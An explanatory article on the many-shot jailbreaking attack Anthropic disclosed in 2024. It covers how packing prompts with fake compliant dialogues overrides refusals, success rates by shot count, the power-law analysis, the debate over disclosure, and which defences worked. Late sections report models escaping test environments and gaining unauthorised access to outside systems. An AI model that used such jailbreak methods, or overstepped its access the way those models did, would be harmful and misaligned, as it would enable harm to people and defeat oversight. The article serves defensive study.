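# Anthropic's 2024 disclosure of many-shot jailbreaking and how its mitigations held up

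## What is many-shot jailbreaking, and what did Anthropic measure?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a technique for getting a large language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an AI assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end, and the model tends to comply with that one too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed the technique on 2 April 2024 in a blog post, *Many-shot jailbreaking*. Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported the experiments in a paper of the same date, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), and revised it later that year for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

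A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. After its initial training on a large amount of text, it will continue nearly anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers therefore add safety training, which fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests. They usually combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A jailbreak is any method of getting around the model's refusals.

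Many-shot jailbreaking needs a long context window, which is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic, the context window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, or the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

Many-shot jailbreaking also needs in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A prompt might list "banana: yellow", "grass: green" and "blood: red" and end with "sky:". The model will supply a colour without being told to. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a later paper on defences, credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with the first demonstration of this ability and notes how much control it gives ordinary users over a model's output.

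### The attack and its short predecessors

Anthropic describes a prompt containing invented dialogues in which a user asks potentially harmful questions and an assistant readily answers every one. Each dialogue counts as one shot. The prompt ends with the question the attacker wants answered. With one dialogue or a handful, the model's safety training still works and it will probably refuse. With a very large number (Anthropic tested up to 256), the model answers the final question. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights and doesn't change them.

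Earlier papers had described a short version of this attack. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as "few-shot hacking", and *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) studied it as the "in-context attack". Anil and colleagues credit both papers. Their own contribution was to lengthen the prompt and measure the effect. In their analysis, the safety training of the time was effective against the short version but not the long one.

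The basic attack required access through an API, the programming interface that developers use to send text to a model. Consumer chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue history, so a typical chatbot user in 2024 could not have run the attack in the form that Anthropic tested.

### Tests on Claude 2.0 and four other models

Anil and colleagues used three test sets. The one closest to real misuse contains about 10,000 harmful requests in four categories, which the team based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They drew 512 requests from each category for their measurements. To score the answers, they prompted Claude 2.0 with about a dozen hand-labelled examples to separate refusals from potentially harmful responses. This classifier was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases.

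The malevolent-personality set contains yes/no questions, published by Perez and colleagues in 2022, about traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The insult set contains 568 harmless questions that people had written for another purpose, and the attack succeeds if the model replies with abuse.

Most of the experiments ran on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model of 2023. The paper sums up the results by stating that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. On the harmful requests "consistently" needs some unpacking. These are the attack success rates, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, as Anil and colleagues tabulated them:

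| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

At 205 shots, the longest prompts in the table, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests and about a quarter of the deceptive ones. The 39% success rate on violent or hateful requests is more than enough for an attacker who can try again with another request. Individual figures below 2% mean little because the classifier errs in about 2% of cases, but the rise after 16 shots is far too large for classifier error to explain.

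The team extended these prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau in the overall rate of harmful answers. In the last step, from 128 to 205 shots, the rate rose by only three percentage points in the discrimination category but by more than twenty in the deception category.

Insults were much easier to elicit. Claude 2.0 was abusive more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time at 256 shots. A general statement that nothing happens at 5 shots therefore fits the harmful requests better than the insults. The standard for insults was also looser, since the classifier counted any reply with a rude, mean or irreverent passage.

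To compare models across companies, the team put the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough for all five to adopt the harmful behaviour, and with enough shots the rate of harmful answers approached 100%, although Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many examples it could take. The team left out Google DeepMind's models because they did not expose the probabilities needed for the main measurement.

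It is easier to get a harmful answer to a yes/no question than to a request for dangerous instructions, because the answer is a single word that random guessing would often produce. The result is therefore good evidence that examples in the prompt can steer models from several developers, but weaker evidence that 128 shots would have got weapons advice out of GPT-4. The paper does not report testing GPT-4 on the harmful requests. All five models date from 2023, and their developers have long since replaced them, so the specific shot counts apply to that generation of models.

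A separate group within the project, led by Rajashree Agrawal, repeated the test on Claude 2.0 with its own code and HarmBench, a public benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024. HarmBench is a collection of harmful behaviours with a standard procedure for scoring attacks. The group used its 200 "standard" behaviours, which range from harassment to cybercrime and chemical weapons. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of them. The best earlier black-box attack that HarmBench reported for Claude 2.0, where the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, succeeded on 2%.

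To get the two percentages, Agrawal's group scored answers with GPT-4, while HarmBench used its own classifier. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large sample, and where they disagreed, GPT-4 was usually the one that rated the answer harmless. Using GPT-4 therefore probably lowered the measured success rate of many-shot jailbreaking, and the change of judge cannot explain a fifteenfold gap. Anil and colleagues fairly call the exercise an unofficial replication, since the code was independent but the people who ran it were co-authors.

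### The power law

Counting harmful answers is a blunt instrument while they are rare. If a model gives none at 4 shots and none at 8, the count cannot reveal whether it has moved any closer to giving one. The team therefore also measured negative log-likelihood, which expresses how improbable the model finds a given answer. They took a request q\* together with a harmful answer a\* that already existed, placed n example pairs in front of it, and read off the probability P that the model assigned to that answer:

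−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

Here q₁ to qₙ are the questions in the invented dialogues and a₁ to aₙ the harmful answers to them. A value of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce a\*, and higher values mean that it was less likely to. Averaged over many requests and many sets of examples, the measurements followed this formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

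E is the average and n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how fast a harmful answer becomes likelier with more examples, and K is the floor that the average approaches as n grows. Each doubling of n multiplies the part above the floor by 2^(−α). If K is zero, the formula is a pure power law, which appears as a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

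Anil and colleagues call the height of the line the intercept and interpret it as the likelihood of a harmful answer with no examples. However, the formula has no finite value at n = 0, and the models' results followed the line only after enough shots. In an appendix, the researchers give a "bounded" version that replaces n^(−α) with (1 + n/n_c)^(−α), where n_c is an extra fitted constant. This version is finite at n = 0 and fits the data better at small n, though adding a constant nearly always improves a fit.

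The power law describes log-likelihood, not the attack success rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a yes/no question has C = 10, α = 1 and K = 0. The negative log-likelihood then falls from 10 at one shot to 2.5 at four, 0.63 at sixteen and 0.16 at sixty-four. With natural logarithms, the probabilities of the harmful answer are about 0.005%, 8%, 54% and 86%. Someone who only counted harmful answers would see an apparently safe model suddenly become unsafe, even though the negative log-likelihood had been falling steadily from the start.

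The likelihood of a particular answer and the percentage of successful attacks diverge further when answers are long. The team summed the negative log-likelihood over every token of one particular answer, and the totals for harmful requests ran into the hundreds, which makes that exact wording extremely improbable. The model may still give some other harmful answer most of the time. The formula can forecast how the likelihood of a given answer will change as prompts lengthen, but researchers still have to count successful attacks separately to find their percentage.

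The formula helps in judging defences because it separates two kinds of improvement. Raising the intercept means the attacker needs more examples, while bringing the exponent near zero would stop additional examples from helping. In the 2024 tests, fine-tuning raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged.

Anil and colleagues published no error bars for their power law, arguing that the same trend on many datasets is worth more than a precise figure on one. Outsiders cannot rerun the study as it stands because most of the code, data and models are proprietary. They can look for the same pattern in other models, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports finding it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights anyone can download.

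### Why it looks like ordinary in-context learning

If the attack is simply in-context learning with harmful examples, harmless examples should produce the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues tested six harmless question sets, on topics such as trivia, logic and common sense. In each, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer fell along a power law as the number of examples grew. This agreed with Xiong and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in the amount of preceding text.

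Curves of the same shape do not prove a shared mechanism, and the paper claims only "some evidence" for one. The comparison was also inexact, because the harmless tests ran on the base model for Claude 2.0, before the fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant. Still, a shared mechanism is the natural interpretation. If it is correct, a defence that stops a model from learning harmful patterns in its prompt may also damage its ability to learn useful ones.

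Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by treating the model as approximating a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior belief about what kind of text it is in and updates on each example. On this account, safety training makes the harmful assistant an unlikely hypothesis but doesn't eliminate it, and enough examples make it likely again. To test this, they suppressed a behaviour through fine-tuning and then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. Their scaling law accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, and in experiments on GPT-2 models it was as accurate as existing scaling laws. These results support the link to in-context learning, but they also mean that a good fit to the power law doesn't show that it is the right formula.

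The team also looked for a simple mechanism that would produce such a curve. Their toy model simplifies the transformer, the type of neural network behind all these systems. A transformer's attention heads each gather information from earlier positions in the text and pass on a weighted average of it. The toy model uses a single head to do this. In the earlier list of colours, each example i contributes a vector vᵢ, a list of numbers that reflects partly the general task ("name the colour") and partly something specific to that example ("say red"). The head averages the n vectors, and the rest of the network computes an answer from the average and the final question.

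As n grows, the average settles towards a limit v, and the exponent depends on how quickly it gets there. In the April 2024 version Anil and colleagues worked through two cases:

- With identical examples, every vᵢ already equals v. The only disturbance comes from a marker at the very start of the text, which also attracts some of the head's attention. Its share is c/(n + c), where c is the marker's weight relative to that of one example. For large n this shrinks like 1/n, so the exponent is 1.
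- With varied examples, the peculiarities have to cancel in the average. By the central limit theorem, what remains of them shrinks like 1/√n. This is slower than the marker's effect and so dominates it, and the exponent is 1/2.

Finally, a small shift in the average that the head outputs produces a roughly proportional shift in the probability of a harmful answer. As long as that probability approaches a limit above zero, its logarithm approaches its own limit at the same rate.

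The NeurIPS version changes the result for varied examples. Anil and colleagues now average over many random choices of examples before measuring the distance from the limit. Deviations of size 1/√n raise the probability in some prompts and lower it in others, so they cancel to first order. The remaining second-order term comes from the curvature of the probability function and shrinks like 1/n, so the exponent is 1 for varied examples as well. The revision makes better sense because the measured law describes an average over prompts.

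Neither version of the toy model explains the exponents the team measured. The toy model's exponent follows from the arithmetic of averaging and is the same for small and large networks, whereas the exponents fitted to the attack varied with model size. The paper leaves tests of the mechanism to future work. For now, the toy model shows little more than that a power law is unsurprising when a network averages over its examples.

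### Larger models

To test the effect of model size, the team ran the attack on five models from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning and labelled from "tiny" to "huge" without parameter counts. The larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anthropic said in-context learning was the likely explanation, since larger models tend to be better at it, at least on some tasks. The company called the result particularly concerning because the largest models are potentially the most harmful.

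An appendix to the same paper contains a fit that points another way. It covers an older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and treats the negative log-likelihood as a joint function of the number of shots n and the number of parameters N:

NLL(n, N) = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The six constants C_n, n_c, α_n, C_N, N_c and α_N are fitted to the data. The left term depends only on the number of examples, and the right term only on model size. A larger model therefore starts from a better position and ends at a lower floor, but α_n, the exponent for examples, is the same at every size. Anil and colleagues found that the equation described results well on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but did not hold for the psychopathy questions.

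The two findings involve different models and partly different tasks, so they can both be true. Together they undercut any general rule that larger models learn faster from examples. The paper reports trying the equal-exponent fit on only one harmful test, where it failed, so size may matter more there. But the evidence that size raises the exponent for this attack comes from a single family of 2023 models whose sizes Anthropic did not disclose.

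## Why did Anthropic publish it, and how was it received?

Before Anthropic published its blog post on many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, it had described the attack in confidence to researchers at universities and rival AI companies. It had also added some mitigations to its own systems and was still working on others when the post appeared.

According to the NeurIPS version of Anthropic's paper, once the team had seen how well the attack worked, it held a "responsible disclosure meeting" with providers of large language models and shared its findings, including those on mitigations. In the accompanying checklist, the team explained that it held the meeting before submitting the paper so that providers would have time to prepare their systems.

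In responsible disclosure, a practice from software security, a person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and holds back the details until the maker has had a chance to fix it. Outsiders can't judge whether that worked here, because neither the blog post nor the paper states who attended, how much time they had before 2 April or what they changed. The paper describes the attendees in one place as "many" providers and in another as "some of the largest". The remark about submission doesn't establish how much notice they had, because the conference submission and the blog post were separate events. Anthropic also didn't say which mitigations it had put into its own products.

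### The four reasons

Anthropic's blog post gives four reasons for publishing, the first of which was to get the attack fixed sooner. Anthropic had found it "not trivial to deal with" and hoped that other researchers would make quicker progress if they knew about it. This reason only partly justifies publication, since several of the companies best placed to fix the problem already knew about it from the briefings. Publication also informed smaller developers, academics who had not been briefed, and businesses building products on another company's model. Later researchers did take up the problem, for instance in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Outsiders can't tell whether publication also sped up the work inside the large companies, because those companies had a head start of unknown length.

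Anthropic also wanted to encourage a culture in which model providers and researchers share exploits openly. Taken literally, that goal supports the briefings more than a blog post, since providers and researchers can share an exploit among themselves without publishing it. But Anthropic was mainly documenting a failure of its own product, and when one company does this publicly, with figures, it is easier for others to do the same.

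Outside researchers had already set a precedent for advance warning. In July 2023 a team including Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University published a method for generating character strings that made chatbots ignore their safety training. According to Fast Company, the researchers warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first. This gave the companies time to block the exact strings in the paper but not attacks of that kind in general, and Kolter reportedly had thousands more strings. The companies' public replies were polite and unspecific. The New York Times (2023) quoted Michael Sellitto of Anthropic as saying "There is more work to be done", while OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure.

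That episode suggests that private notice is less useful for a general weakness than for a specific bug. Many-shot jailbreaking is also a general weakness, with no fixed wording for a company to block, so even a long notice period might not have produced a full fix.

The third reason was that somebody else would probably find the attack soon, if they hadn't already, and there is good evidence for this. Two papers had described the short version of the attack in 2023. That same year, Wolf and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that, if a model treats its prompt as evidence in a Bayesian way, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. The NeurIPS version of Anthropic's paper also cites two groups, Agarwal and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who were scaling up from a few examples to many at the same time for ordinary tasks, which is a short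 step from using harmful examples.

Attackers would probably have discovered the method anyway, but that only partly justifies publishing it. A capable attacker might have found it within months, but a less capable one might have learned of it only from the announcement. Anthropic offered no evidence that anyone was already using it.

Anthropic's last reason was that future models might pose "truly catastrophic risks", though it did not think the best models of early 2024 did. It therefore wanted developers to work on jailbreaks before anyone could use them on a model capable of serious harm. This argument depends on a fix arriving before the dangerous models do. Nobody can withdraw a published method, and if it still works when more capable models appear, the early disclosure will have helped the people who misuse them.

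### The case against publishing

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic wrote the paper's Broader Impacts statement, which is more open about the risks than the blog post. In it, Anthropic concedes that malicious actors can "easily adopt" the method and that the harms from jailbroken models are significant, but judges that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk of such methods spreading. Ganguli's argument is again about timing. Few organisations were then using language models in high-stakes fields such as defence, healthcare and civil infrastructure, but he expected that to change rapidly and thought it better for society to find and fix the problems first. The statement does not quantify the harm or the benefit.

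It also acknowledges that many-shot jailbreaking may never be fully mitigated. In that case, Ganguli wrote, the findings could still influence public policy by strengthening the case for responsible development. This is a much smaller benefit than a fix. Without a fix, publication gives attackers a lasting method and defenders mainly a warning.

The warning still has some value, because a longer context window had looked like a harmless product improvement but made possible an attack that developers had not anticipated. Ganguli advised having one team check the safety of even minor updates while another looks for new exploits, before the product reaches users.

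The team was more confident in at least one part of the NeurIPS version, the checklist, where they described the paper as providing "an effective mitigation". This presumably means the warning defence, a written caution placed around the user's prompt, which had done very well in one test. But in the same paper the team left the defence's effect on the model's usefulness to future work, so it was too early to call it effective for a company to deploy.

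Much of the case against publishing follows from these admissions. The method was simple and usable, and Anthropic published it, along with measurements of how well it worked, before anyone had a full fix. Developers who had not been briefed learned about it at the same time as attackers.

The damage was limited because the basic attack required API access, which ruled out ordinary chatbot users. In addition, anyone running a downloadable model on their own computer could already override its safety training by fine-tuning it, as Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023. A prompt was cheaper and easier, as Ganguli pointed out, but these models were already insecure.

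Papers from 2023 had already described the short version of the attack, so one could also object that Anthropic had little to disclose. Anthropic's answer is that the scaling result was new and mattered for defences, because safety training that is adequate for short prompts fails against long ones. This seems right, since a researcher who knew only the 2023 papers could reasonably have concluded that existing training was enough to control the problem.

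The objection exposes a tension in Anthropic's position, since an attack obvious enough for others to find soon sounds like a poor candidate for a research contribution. The two claims are compatible because the contribution went beyond the attack itself. An attacker could discover by trial and error that longer prompts work better, but finding the power law, and that fine-tuning mostly raised the intercept, took systematic measurement and access to models in training. These findings are more useful to someone building a defence. They can also help attackers because, according to the paper, the law makes it possible to forecast how long a prompt has to be.

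### Press coverage and comment

TechCrunch reported the finding on the day of publication. The Guardian published an article by Alex Hern on 3 April, and Live Science and The Decoder also covered the finding. News Minimalist's *New "many-shot jailbreaking" technique exploits large language models* (2024), a short summary of the TechCrunch report, highlights the bomb-making example, the role of longer context windows and Anthropic's decision to share its findings with other developers.

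The summary also wrongly describes the attacker as first priming the model with harmless questions, when the questions in the invented dialogues are potentially harmful. A reader of the summary might conclude that any long, innocent conversation weakens a model's refusals, which Anthropic did not claim.

Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* focused more on defences. It explained the warning defence, credited it with cutting attack success from 61% to 2%, and reported Anthropic's caution that such measures might make the models less useful. That caution matters when judging whether Anthropic disclosed a remedy along with the attack.

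Some commentators that month were pessimistic about jailbreaks in general. Data Machina (2024), a machine learning newsletter, said that jailbreaking was easy despite the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on safety, and that attacks were becoming easier and more effective as models improved. It pointed readers to a new post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, entitled "An unending array of jailbreaking attacks could be the death of LLMs". The title is about LLMs in general and does not show that Marcus was responding to Anthropic's paper or that he opposed its publication.

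### Would the same reasons hold in 2026?

The judgement about catastrophic risk has weakened most. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, treats the model as reaching the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known types of weapon. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the models of 2024, but a company that found an equally simple and general jailbreak today could not justify publishing it immediately by saying that little was at stake. It would have a stronger reason to keep the details private until a defence worked.

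Publishing an attack may still lead to a faster fix by reaching researchers who would otherwise not hear about it. The argument that others would discover an attack like this on their own also still holds, at least when it is this simple. It is harder to say how far the culture of sharing has developed, because the record since 2024 is mixed.

Reports of jailbreaks now sometimes go through the same channels as reports of software flaws. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, an organisation at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, published a public vulnerability note titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The jailbreaks affected several companies' services. One note can alert many developers and their customers at once, without relying on a competitor to organise a meeting.

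Developers have also followed one another's example in reporting accidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. These were testing incidents, not jailbreaks, but the sequence is close to what Anthropic had said it wanted in 2024.

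A jailbreak report in June 2026 was handled very differently. According to Techdirt (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the US government to a jailbreak of Anthropic's newly released models. The Trump administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

The seriousness of that jailbreak is disputed. According to an account on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic gave the White House's report on it to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, for an unpaid appraisal. The blog also includes the objection that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, like those people make when finding and fixing software flaws. On this view, a developer could not block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison feared that officials were ready to ban any model that could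 help people secure their code.

The episode changes the incentives for disclosing flaws. In 2024 Anthropic could tell its rivals about a weakness in everyone's models and expect, at worst, some bad publicity. If a report can now lead a government to restrict a product within days of its release, a developer risks more by disclosing a flaw, and a competitor may benefit from reporting one to the authorities.

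A security researcher has also complained that Anthropic did not answer his messages, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported on 5 December 2026, linking to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The site's article, *Anthropic* (2026), says that he and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon's CERT group had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market flotation, he retried one, which he calls Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked.

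This is one researcher's account of his dealings with the company, and a retest of one jailbreak is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats most reports. If it is accurate, though, the failure is more basic than a slow reply, because blocking prompts that a company already has is the easy part of the job, and developers managed it in 2023. A jailbreak called Inception also appears in the CERT Coordination Center's note of April 2025. If the two are the same, Anthropic had more than a year and a half of public notice, far more than someone who discovers an attack would normally be expected to give.

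## Which defences did the 2024 study test, and what did each do?

Anthropic's researchers tested five defences on Claude models. Three fine-tuned the model, and the other two added text to the prompt. Fine-tuning forced the attacker to use more examples but never stopped the attack. Adding refusal examples to the prompt barely helped, while adding a written warning cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

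### Intercept and exponent

A defence can appear fully effective in a test but still fail against a longer prompt, so Anthropic's researchers judged fine-tuning by how it changed the power law C·n^(−α) + K, where C sets the intercept and α is the exponent.

The exponent α strongly affects how many shots an attacker needs. Suppose, for illustration, that K is zero and the model complies once the negative log-likelihood falls to 1. The attacker then needs n = C^(1/α) shots, because that is where C·n^(−α) equals 1.

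| Change to the model | C | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Double C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Halve α | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

If each dialogue takes 300 tokens, the jailbreak succeeds on the original model after about 19,000 tokens and on the model with the doubled C after about 77,000. Halving the exponent raises the number needed to about 1.2 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold.

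An exponent of zero would stop the attack at any length, because the negative log-likelihood would stay at 8 however many examples the attacker added. A floor K above the threshold of 1 would also stop it, because the curve would level off before reaching the threshold. The team concluded that an effective solution had to reduce the exponent or raise K. Fine-tuning did not significantly change K in their tests.

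The threshold of 1 is a convenience. In practice, the threshold depends on the test set and on whether researchers sum the negative log-likelihood over a whole answer or average it per token. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* estimated a threshold of around 1.0 per token for one of its test sets.

Raising the intercept still helps. In the example, doubling C quadruples the number of shots an attack needs, and multiplying C by eight raises the number to 4,096, the same as halving the exponent does. Anthropic's researchers conceded that a higher intercept might be enough for a deployed model with a bounded context window, since an attacker can't use more examples than the window holds. They doubted that the protection would last, because attackers had ways to lower the intercept again. Context windows were also growing quickly, so a margin that was safe for one product might not be safe for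 its successor.

### Why Anthropic didn't shorten the context window

A developer could also limit the number of shots by shrinking the context window. Anthropic called this the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but rejected it because users would lose the benefits of longer inputs. A window large enough for a long report or a large body of code also has room for an attacker's dialogues.

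The cap on context length would also have had to be very tight. Returning to the 4,000-token window of early 2023 would have blocked the longest attacks, but not every version of them. At 300 tokens per dialogue, that window holds about 13 dialogues. With 16 dialogues, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the requests in any category, so the cap would have been a large improvement. But about 8 dialogues were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users more often than not, and the attack had worked against Llama 2 on the yes/no questions within a window of that size.

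### Ordinary safety training

The team first tested whether developers could solve the problem by putting more computing power and data into their existing safety training. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the insult set for both methods and the deceptive requests for reinforcement learning only.

Both methods raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely at every prompt length the team measured, but adding examples still made them more likely at the same rate.

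According to one figure caption in the paper, training *decreases* the intercept, which contradicts the main text. The caption is probably a slip. The team sometimes uses "intercept" to mean the likelihood of a harmful answer with no examples, which falls as the line on the graph rises.

The intercept rose so sharply during reinforcement learning that the team checked whether the rise was an artefact. Reinforcement learning can change a model's effective temperature, which governs how strongly it favours the most likely next tokens. If training had only made Claude favour its preferred wording more strongly, any answer in different wording would have looked less likely without the model being any safer. The team recalculated the likelihoods of insulting answers at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. A temperature of 1.3 lowered the intercept the most, but only by a little compared with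 the rise, so temperature was not the main cause.

These measurements come from different stages of Anthropic's existing training, so the conclusion about much more training is an extrapolation. It is reasonable because the slope showed no sign of flattening under either method.

### Training against the attack itself

Ordinary safety training contains few or no prompts that look like a many-shot attack, so the team next tried training the model on such prompts, using both methods.

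For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers built prompts in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless. In all eight combinations, the answer the model trained on was harmless. They included the entirely harmlessancombinations so that the model would resist the attack without losing its ability to handle long prompts. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 shots, and training ran to about a billion tokens. The researchers then tested the model with up to 30 shots to see whether the training carried over to longer prompts.

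The defence carried over only in part. The intercept rose and the exponent was largely unaffected, so the model started from a safer position but still learned harmful behaviour from the examples. When the examples contained harmless answers, the curve for harmless answers went flat. The team's explanation was that the model had already learned to give such answers and gained nothing more from seeing them. It could evidently still learn from its prompt, because harmful examples continued to affect it.

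In its blog post, Anthropic said this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak", with harmful outputs eventually appearing as the number of dialogues grew. The paper's evidence for this is less direct than that wording suggests. For the targeted training, it reports likelihoods at up to about 30 shots, but no count of harmful answers to prompts with hundreds of shots. The conclusion that the defence eventually fails is therefore an extrapolation. The unchanged slope makes it a sound one, but training on at most 10 shots was a modest attempt, and the team did not report trying longer attacks.

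Unlike supervised fine-tuning, targeted reinforcement learning had the model write its own answers. The team replaced the harmlessness part of the usual training prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. These attacks still worked on the model at that stage, so it produced harmful answers, which the scoring system penalised. The result was much the same as with supervised fine-tuning, with a higher intercept and an unchanged exponent. Changing the share of attack prompts, up to half the mix, made no qualitative difference.

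Anthropic identified the model in this experiment as Claude Instant in April 2024, and as a smaller Claude 2.0 model in the NeurIPS version of the paper. Both names may refer to the same model. Either way, it was smaller than the model the team used for most of its other results, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from examples.

Reinforcement learning also made the harmless answers in the test set less likely, which supervised fine-tuning had not done. The team suggested that the model's style had drifted away from the test answers because it was also training on general examples of helpful behaviour. If so, the drift may have made the harmful test answers less likely too, and part of the rise in the intercept would reflect a change of style. The temperature check doesn't settle this, because it covered ordinary reinforcement learning and tested for a different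 kind of shift.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that none of the fine-tuning they had studied gave "long-term relief". They wrote that a qualitatively different training method might do better, but that avoiding unintended damage to the model would probably be hard. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* later reported fine-tuning that did flatten the slope.

### Adding text to the prompt

A company that runs its own model can change a user's prompt before it reaches the model. This is much cheaper than retraining, and the company can revise or remove the change at any time. The team tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, using attacks of 8 to 205 shots.

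The refusal-example defence comes from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, where Wei and colleagues call it In-Context Defense. The developer reverses the attack by collecting harmful requests, recording the model's refusals, and placing these pairs before the user's message, hoping the model will continue the pattern of refusing. Anthropic's team used the same 20 questions in every test, with refusals from Claude 2.0 that they checked by hand.

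Against a 205-shot attack, this defence reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. A seven-point gap on 256 test questions could be due to chance, but the paper reports a minor reduction at every attack length tested, so the defence probably did have a small effect. If the attack is a form of in-context learning, the effect was small because the examples of compliance outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one and came later in the prompt. The team acknowledged that adding more refusals might help, but considered it impractical to run a defence that has to grow with the attack.

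Francesco Mosconi developed the warning defence, which the paper calls Cautionary Warning Defense. It places a paragraph before the user's prompt and a shorter reminder after it. The paragraph warns Claude that the next question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its values, invites it to reflect, and allows it to refuse. It adds that the question may also be harmless, so Claude should weigh the intent carefully. The reminder asks Claude to reply only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles. The team described the idea as closely related to work by Xie and colleagues, who tried "self-reminders" as a defence for ChatGPT in 2023.

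With the warning, the success rate of the 205-shot attack fell to 2%, or about five harmful answers to 256 questions. The rate stayed low at the shorter lengths too. The scoring classifier's error rate was about as large, so the true rate could have been somewhat higher or close to zero.

The paper is inconsistent about which questions produced these figures. The main text attributes them to the deception category, while an appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the 61% reported here is much closer to the average over the four categories in the main experiment. There, with no defence and 205 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about 59% of requests on average, and to 72.7% of the deceptive ones. This matters a little because a result that covers violence and illegal goods as well as deception is stronger evidence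 for the warning.

The team reported only attack success rates for these two defences, not their effects on the intercept and exponent, so the case for the warning is incomplete. A 2% success rate at 205 shots could mean that the warning had flattened the slope, or that it had raised the intercept so far that 205 shots were no longer enough. In the second case, a longer attack would eventually succeed, as it would after fine-tuning. This was a practical question even in 2024, because a million-token window has room for thousands of dialogues.

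### Where the 2% figure comes from

The written warning cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, but some readers believed that a classifier, a separate model that screens prompts, had done so. The misunderstanding began with Anthropic's blog post, which reported more success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model receives it. Anthropic attributed the drop to one such technique and didn't mention the warning.

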